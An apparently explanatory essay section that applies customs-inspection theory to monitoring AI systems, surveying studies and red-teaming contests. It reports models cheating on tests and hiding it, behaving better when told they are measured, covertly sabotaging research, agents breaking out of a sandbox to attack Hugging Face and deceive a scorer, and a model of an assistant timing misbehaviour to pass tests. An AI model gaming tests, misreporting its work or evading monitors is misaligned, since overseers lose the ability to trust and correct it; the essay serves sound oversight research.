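A small experiment in November 2026 suggests that AI models are starting to change their behaviour when told it is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

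This is the right kind of comparison because only the line changed, but peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment took a couple of days and tested only one change, the most telling from an earlier study, in a single honeypot. The line was far more obvious than any clue in a realistic test, so the result shows what Fable 5.2 does when told about a test, not how often it recognises one unaided. The model may have read the line as a hint to behave well. But Fable 5.1 saw the same line and hardly changed, so the newer model must respond to such information differently.

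Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as a trap, and it cheated. In some honeypot runs, the numbers in its description of its solution differed from those in its code, which at first made correct alerts look like false alarms. On this evidence, the newer model avoids recognisable traps much more than it avoids cheating in general, so a developer who relied on honeypots would overestimate the improvement.

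Explicit warnings can change a model's behaviour even when there is no sign that it has worked out for itself that it is being tested. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure, which resembles displacement in customs. Four models cheated more under a warning than without one. The overall rate could have fallen because models were following instructions or because they were deterred by the risk of detection, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

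Other models make little effort to conceal what they do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. Their reasoning often revealed more than their answers. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own case as an acceptable exception. A monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching this, unlike one that relies on asking the model afterwards.

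### Tests that found no sabotage

By contrast, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also describes an experiment in which two earlier Gemini models could not evade a monitor on hard questions without a significant loss of accuracy.

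These tests measure evasion directly, so they are more relevant to the question than any cheating rate. They should considerably weaken the view that capable models routinely work against their monitors. But like random customs examinations that find nothing, they only put an upper limit on how often sabotage happens in the situations tested. They would also be less reassuring if the model had recognised them as tests. In its report, Google assesses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its work on misuse, so it evidently considers this possibility worth checking.

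Tests of other models have had worse results. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published transcripts in which several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, covertly sabotaged AI research that they objected to. The researchers start each section with the clearest transcript they found, so the most striking cases are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. They also treat the models' written reasoning with caution because it may not be faithful. Sabotaging an experiment is also different from sabotaging the monitor that watches it. The two sets of results are compatible if models differ or if behaviour depends heavily on the situation, and there is good evidence for both explanations.

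Evading a monitor takes ability as well as inclination. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark did not exist yet. A high score shows that a model can keep something out of its chain of thought when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

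### Outside users who search for inputs that pass

People who try to get forbidden material out of an AI system are the closest parallel to smugglers. They know what they want, see which attempts fail, and can try again. Companies study them through red teaming, in which authorized people attack a system so its developers can find weaknesses.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes results from the company's red-teaming competitions. In a contest held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

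A low rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is 7% when p is 0.3%, 51% when p is 2.8%, and 95% when p is 11.4%. The contest data contradict this assumption. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Skill evidently varies a great deal, and a person who finds one input that works can presumably reuse it. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from a casual user and understates the danger from an expert.

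In a contest held with AISI in spring 2025, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). That 3.4% success rate is slightly above the figure for November 2026, but the two rates don't show a trend because the models and targets were different. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter says that a plain order to ignore previous instructions once worked, and that attackers now write far more elaborate text, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

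Contest figures differ from those for a working service because participants compete for prizes and have permission to attack. On a working service, the developer can suspend a user whose messages keep triggering alerts, which makes each attempt riskier. Contests also count a success whenever the model does something it should have refused to do. The published totals don't separate the model's refusals from the effect of any classifier monitoring it, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight classifiers.

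### Differences between models

The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

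| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top may not mean much, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8%, but the large ones are clear. Capable models therefore don't inevitably cheat often. A developer's choices seem to matter, because Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

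The rates depend on the test as well as the model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often in peralice's honeypots. Newer models from Anthropic and Google tend to do better than older ones, which could be due to better training or better recognition of tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial. Running the same scenarios with and without a line like peralice's would help distinguish the two explanations.

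A low rate is still valuable. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses the argument that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this argument some support. According to InternetUA, it found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

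In at least one case, AI agents that cheated on a test also tried to get past its checker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goodfire describes the attack as reconnaissance to find out how to get away with cheating on the evaluation. Faisal puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200 and says they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The scorer was there to grade the agents rather than police them, but its grade determined whether they passed.

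## Which border findings carry over to AI monitoring

Whether a finding about smugglers also holds for AI systems depends on the conditions that produced it. Border inspectors have limited time and information, as do most teams that monitor AI. But smugglers remember past inspections, profit from the goods and fear prison, and an AI model may do none of these things. Several researchers have applied inspection games and audit theory to AI, but much of the comparison is still extrapolated from customs and appears to be untested on AI systems.

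### Flagged cases are a biased sample

Teams that monitor deployed AI systems usually have selective labels too, because reviewers read what a classifier flags and little else. The problem is smaller during development. If the task is to write code, for example, software can test every answer.

For tasks without such a test, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review scheme. A solver model answers questions, and an auditor model flags the answers it rates as wrong. A judge, such as a human expert, reviews every flagged answer and a random share ρ of the unflagged ones. Software makes the random draw after the answer and the flag are fixed, and hides it from both models. To estimate the total number of errors, the team counts each reviewed unflagged answer 1/ρ times, because it also represents unflagged answers the judge didn't review.

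Suppose the solver gives 10,000 answers, the auditor flags 500, and the judge finds 300 of those wrong. With ρ at 5%, the judge also reviews 475 of the 9,500 unflagged answers and finds 19 wrong. Scaling up from 5% gives an estimated 380 missed errors, for a total of 680, or 6.8% of all answers. Counting only the confirmed flags would give 3%. The estimate is rough, since 19 finds are consistent with about 230 to 590 missed errors. If ρ were 1%, the estimate of missed errors would be based on only about four finds.

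Agarwal and colleagues point out that this method measures what the judge considers errors, and the judge may be wrong. They also warn against recording unreviewed answers as correct in the training data. A customs service would make the same mistake if it recorded every released consignment as lawful. The scheme remains a proposal because their experiments used programming tasks in which software could check the answers.

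*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes algorithms that send as few decisions as possible to a reviewer while capping the share of errors that escape review. The simplest algorithm keeps that share close to the cap for any data, even when the AI's confidence scores are poor. But the analysis assumes the reviewer is always right. If 10% of errors escape review and the reviewer recognises only 60% of the rest, 46% of all errors get through.

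A monitoring team should set aside some review time for unflagged cases and record why it selected each one. It can then estimate what it missed and report that estimate alongside the number of alerts.

### Pressure on one signal moves behaviour elsewhere

Displacement requires an alternative that the monitor doesn't cover and that is not much harder than the original behaviour. In AI training, the alternative only has to appear in some of the model's attempts for rewards to make it more common. Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts afterwards, which suggests that such alternatives can exist in AI training.

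A smuggler can change routes the day after a seizure, but a model with fixed weights can't adapt to past alerts unless it has some memory of them. Its users can adapt at any time. Displacement by the model itself is most likely after a new training run, so a team should repeat its independent measurements then. This follows from how training works, although no study seems to have compared how quickly smugglers and models adapt.

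The team should also keep at least one measure of violations out of training, so the model can't learn to satisfy it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

Behaviour can also shift because the permitted route is closed. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, gave seven models simulated tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each task had a normal tool and a risky one that the instructions warned against. When the normal tool failed permanently instead of temporarily, use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 combinations of model and task and fell in none. Before adding checks on a forbidden action, a team should make sure the agent has a permitted way to finish the task or report that it can't.

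### Visible decisions reveal the rule

Chatbot users can learn a monitor's rule much as smugglers do, by seeing which requests the system refuses. A deployed model without memory can't, but training gives it a similar opportunity, because every reward that depends on a monitor's verdict carries information about the monitor's rule. The Carnival Booth analysis assumed unlimited trial runs without penalty, which was unrealistic for terrorists but is nearly true of a model in training.

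Developers can reduce this leak by withholding some verdicts from training, but then they can't use those verdicts to correct the model. They also have to be careful about what they publish, because a secret set of test cases becomes less useful once its contents appear online. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that current models train on much of the internet and may be able to search it, so they might recognise any published test.

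The human side of AI development is closer to customs. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, apply Stackelberg security games to the people who rate AI answers for training. Corrupting 1 to 5% of these ratings can noticeably change a model's outputs. They propose that the developer commit to a randomised audit plan designed on the assumption that dishonest raters know it. They concede that raters would not see the whole plan, but raters can often learn whose work gets rechecked. A plan that works despite such leaks should also work when raters learn less.

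Kim, Choo and colleagues deliberately treat people and institutions, not the AI model, as the strategic party. The findings on smugglers apply to raters with little adjustment, because raters remember past audits and may have money at stake. The hard part in practice is estimating how much harm each corrupted rating would do, which the game needs as an input. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the game assumes a very strong attacker and suggest studying what guarantees hold against weaker ones.

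### What random review can and cannot do

Random checks limit what offenders can learn only if every act can be selected and nobody can predict which ones will be. AI developers can meet these conditions more easily than customs can. Software can select cases after an agent has finished, so there is no list to leak in advance. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by alerts, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

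Random review is a weak deterrent at the rates a developer could afford. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, training sometimes gives the solver an extra reward Ω for an answer that is persuasive but wrong. Let G be the difference in reward between an answer that passes and one that the judge rejects. Wrong answers reach the judge with probability q_w and correct ones with probability q_c. The judge rejects a wrong answer with probability t and a correct one with probability f. If the solver can reliably choose between right and wrong answers, training favours right ones when

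G × (q_w t − q_c f) > Ω.

Suppose t is 60% and f is 5%. If the only review is a random 5% of all answers, the bracket is 0.05 × 0.55, or 0.0275, so G must be more than 36 times Ω. Now suppose an auditor also flags 70% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Then q_w is 71.5%, q_c is 9.75%, and G must be more than about 2.4 times Ω. In this example, the targeted flags provide nearly all the deterrence, and random review is useful mainly for measuring what the flags miss.

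Unpredictable timing also doesn't hide what reviewers overlook. Chilean fish vendors learned that hake they hid or claimed was frozen usually passed inspection, and a model in training could similarly learn behaviour that its reviewers fail to recognise. A team therefore needs to vary how it reviews as well as when, for example by sometimes running the code an agent wrote instead of reading it.

### An auditor that stops checking

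Agarwal and colleagues also apply the inspection game to the auditor. It earns a reward C for catching a wrong answer, pays a cost A for every check, and loses F for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

share of honest answers = (C − A)/(C + F), and share of answers checked = Ω/G.

If C is 1, A is 0.1 and F is 0.5, 60% of answers are honest. The solver's penalty affects only G, so a heavier penalty reduces checking but doesn't change the share of honest answers. Agarwal and colleagues identify this as the penalty paradox from the inspection game. They warn that models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, so they studied what the models learned.

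Researchers trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug or decline. Under one plausible set of fixed rewards, the solver improved until the auditor got too little reward for checking. At a checkpoint midway through training, the auditor declined to check 99.7% of the time, and most of the remaining bugs went unnoticed.

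Their remedy was a controller that kept switching among eight sets of rewards based on the results. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while it stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8%, against 84.0% under the best-known simple reward scheme they tested. The rate fell partly because the solver declined more tasks, and on those problems it got fewer right overall than under the simple scheme. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 99% of the tasks it had declined and 85% of all tasks, so it was mostly declining tasks it would have failed. They ran each method only once, with a small model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

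The border literature suggests a simpler precaution: a monitoring team can commit to a minimum review rate that doesn't fall when reviewers find nothing. Software makes this commitment easier to keep than it is at customs, but managers can still cut the budget.

### Targeting and the cost of faking features

In the two-group example, smugglers' ability to disguise themselves limits how much more often customs can inspect the high-risk group. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent if training can change the features that the monitor uses. The reward that the agent gives up by faking a feature then takes the place of the smuggler's cost of disguise. An agent can change its description of its own work and give up almost no reward, but it can change the record of which files it altered only by altering different files. Research on strategic classification has mostly concerned people, so applying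 it to a model in training is an extrapolation.

Developers have an advantage over customs agencies because they set some of the best screening features themselves, such as which accounts and tools an agent can use. An importer, by contrast, writes its own customs declaration. A team can therefore review agents that can make payments more closely than agents that only draft text, without giving the model an easy way to look harmless. Kim, Choo and colleagues propose dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law according to the likely harm, while allowing for attackers who choose lightly monitored fields.

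Written reasoning is easy to fake in principle, but it still helps in monitoring many current models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which purchasing agents chose a supplier that broke an environmental rule. The agents mentioned the rule in 96% of these cases. The share of cases in which they didn't mention it ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares. A low violation rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining violations are easy to see.

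### Only tests with known answers reveal misses

AI monitors need an equivalent of customs' covert tests, as *The Oversight Gap* (2026) illustrates. It tested nine language models as monitors on cases with known correct verdicts. In the easiest version, the bad cases contained a value of the wrong kind for the field. A 20-line program could identify them all, but the models averaged 60.9% accuracy and the best reached 70%. More capable models were not reliably better. After the researchers added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind, accuracy rose to at least 99.7%. A team that compared the monitors only with one another could have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

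Human reviewers also need cases with known answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which reports a field experiment, recommends two separate sets. In the set used to measure performance, violations should be as rare as in real work. The set used to give reviewers feedback can contain more violations, to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. The same advice would suit planted X-ray images.

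Testing the monitored model is harder, because the model may respond to the test. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. The developer deploys it only if it never writes insecure code in a test. A bad assistant that misbehaves on 1% of tasks, whatever the situation, would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing.

A strategic assistant would choose its rate of misbehaviour, p. If it can't tell tests from real tasks and gains only from misbehaving after deployment, it maximises

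(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, misbehaves about ten times in real use. The tests are still useful because they stop it most of the time and force it to behave well on nearly every task.

Tests become useless if the assistant can be certain that some tasks are real. Suppose it recognises 5% of real tasks for certain and never recognises a test. It can misbehave only when it is sure a task is real, and so pass every test yet misbehave 500 times after deployment. Even 100,000 tests would not catch it. A team would do better to make real tasks harder to distinguish from tests, or to review a random sample of real use.

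Kovařík and colleagues answer several objections. They argue against waiting for more evidence of scheming, because scheming might go unnoticed and solutions take time to develop. They say realistic tests and tools that read a model's internals may not solve the problem, because nobody knows how well future methods will work on future models, and a model could also learn to mislead such tools. They accept that testing could fail for superintelligent AI and so create false confidence, but they consider the evidence for this far from conclusive. The case for waiting has weakened since they wrote, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when a line in its prompt revealed that it was being measured.

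### Rerunning and altering the monitored system

A developer can run the same model through a situation 1,000 times and change one detail each time, which is roughly the experiment customs can't do with a smuggler. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. Developers can't predict a model that fully, because its answers vary at random and nobody knows every situation it will meet. But they can measure small differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a sign of monitoring lowers a violation rate from 5% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 1,500 runs with the sign and 1,500 without it.

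*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests that when several agents might be colluding, an episode can be replayed under different conditions, such as without communication between them. If the coordination stops, the messages were probably sustaining it. Investigators of a smuggling group can't replay events, so they would have to infer this from what happened the one time.

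Developers can also train a system to be easier to monitor. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about itself by rewarding answers that match its actual behaviour. The method outperformed existing oversight techniques. Other models trained on the same data did substantially worse, apparently because they lacked access to the monitored model's internals. The trained model's reports may be less reliable about behaviour that nobody could check during training, so developers would still need tests with known answers.

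### Avoidance without intent

A smuggler who hides cocaine behind a false wall has a plan that an informant can reveal, but training can produce similar concealment without any plan. Kovařík and colleagues give an example from digital evolution, in which researchers wanted to exclude simulated organisms that replicated quickly and so checked replication rates in certain test episodes. The population evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Some weeds have likewise come to resemble crops because farmers pulled out the ones that looked different.

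A team can learn only so much by searching a model's reasoning for signs of a plot. If selection alone shaped the model's behaviour, there may be no plot to find, and the team has to compare behaviour with and without the monitor's influence. Finding no intent shouldn't reassure anyone, because missed violations do the same damage whether or not the model intended them.

### Many copies with the same blind spot

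Suppose reviewers examine a random 5% of an AI system's actions and recognise 60% of the violations they examine. They catch any single violation with a probability of 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. If the system commits 100 violations and each has an independent 3% chance of being caught, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − 0.97^100 = 95%.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for 100 unrelated smugglers with different methods, but much less so for 100 copies of one model, because the copies have the same weights and may break a rule in the same way. If reviewers can't recognise that kind of violation, they catch none of the 100.

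A team doesn't know whether a violation falls into a blind spot. Suppose reviewers always recognise 60% of the kinds of violation and never recognise the other 40%. The chance of catching a single act is still 3%, but if every act is of the same kind, repetition does much less to increase the chance of catching at least one.

| Chance of catching at least one | 1 act | 10 acts | 100 acts | 1,000 acts |
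|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts independent | 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| All acts of one kind, which reviewers may or may not recognise | 3% | 24% | 60% | 60% |
| All acts in a blind spot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More review can't raise the figure in the middle row above 60%. A second type of reviewer could raise it to 84% if it independently recognised 60% of the kinds, but would add nothing if it had the same blind spots. Another language model may well share many of those blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase. Monitors that read the same evidence can also fail together, so *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) recommends counting independent sources of evidence instead of votes. A team choosing a second monitor should therefore check what it catches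 that the existing one misses, which may matter more than its overall accuracy.

Identical copies also help the developer. Once reviewers confirm one violation, they can search every copy's logs for the same pattern and correct all the copies with one update. At the border, by contrast, arresting one smuggler does not change the others' methods.

### Penalties that the system may not respond to

The inspection rate needed to deter an offender, q*, depends on a penalty that the offender wants to avoid. During training, a penalty can change a model's behavior even if the model has no desire to avoid it, because the penalty changes the weights directly. After deployment, a threatened penalty is only text in a prompt, and its effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to such text.

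Okamoto and colleagues tested this with twelve models acting as purchasing agents. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with the required environmental certificate charged $5,200. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%. Five other models always complied, even with the small fine. The inspection game explains why an agent would break the rule when the expected fine is less than the saving, but not why the same agent complied when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study in which daycare centres introduced a fine for late pickups and more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

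Telling a model that someone may check its work has had little consistent effect. Qi and colleagues added such a notice in 35 combinations of model and scenario. False records became more common in five, less common in seven, and did not change in 23. False records were already rare in these tests, so the notice had little room to help. In another set of tests, disclosing that the task was an evaluation reduced false records from 32.4% to 25.4%, but most of the reductions varied between repeats. Statements about what the model or its client stood to gain or lose had mixed effects.

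Punishment between AI agents may even be counterproductive. In experiments where people contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another, punishment tends to sustain contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it slightly reduced contributions by AI agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. The penalties in these experiments come from other players, so the results are only indirect evidence about penalties from a monitor.

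The best form of intervention also differs between models. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a simulated two-seller market. An overseer that could veto prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while a request to revise the price worked better for DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every form of oversight.

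A team should measure how its own model responds to warnings before relying on them, and repeat the test after each update. Blocking a harmful action or removing the permission to take it is more dependable, because both work even if the threat of a penalty doesn't change the model's behavior. Similarly, a customs seizure keeps drugs off the market even when the smuggler isn't afraid of prison.

### Failures that are not strategic

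In inspection games, violations serve a purpose, but many AI failures don't appear to. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but often less consistent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues expect some future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

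If they are right, deterrence is irrelevant to many failures, and customs offers less guidance than quality control. Running a task several times and comparing the results can expose an erratic error, but not one the model makes every time. Erratic violations are also more likely to differ from one another, which brings random review closer to the 95% in the independent case, while consistent violations are the most likely to share a blind spot.

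The evidence is limited because the experiments used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Variance also doesn't rule out strategic misbehavior. Kovařík and colleagues describe a strategic assistant that misbehaves at random on about one task in 1,000, so its violations would look erratic too. A team could distinguish strategic violations from accidental errors by rerunning the tasks with and without signs of monitoring, since there is no obvious reason for accidental errors to become rarer when the model can tell that someone is watching.

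An agent that is unreliable but not adversarial can help direct its own oversight. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent decides at each step whether to act or ask, while a human decides whether to trust it or oversee it. The two learn together where to use the human's limited time, and the paper gives conditions under which giving the agent more autonomy remains safe for the human. Trusted-trader programmes rely on similar cooperation, and both arrangements fail when the trader or agent hides a problem or doesn't know about it. A team that lets an agent ask for review should therefore also review a random sample of the steps at which it didn't ask.
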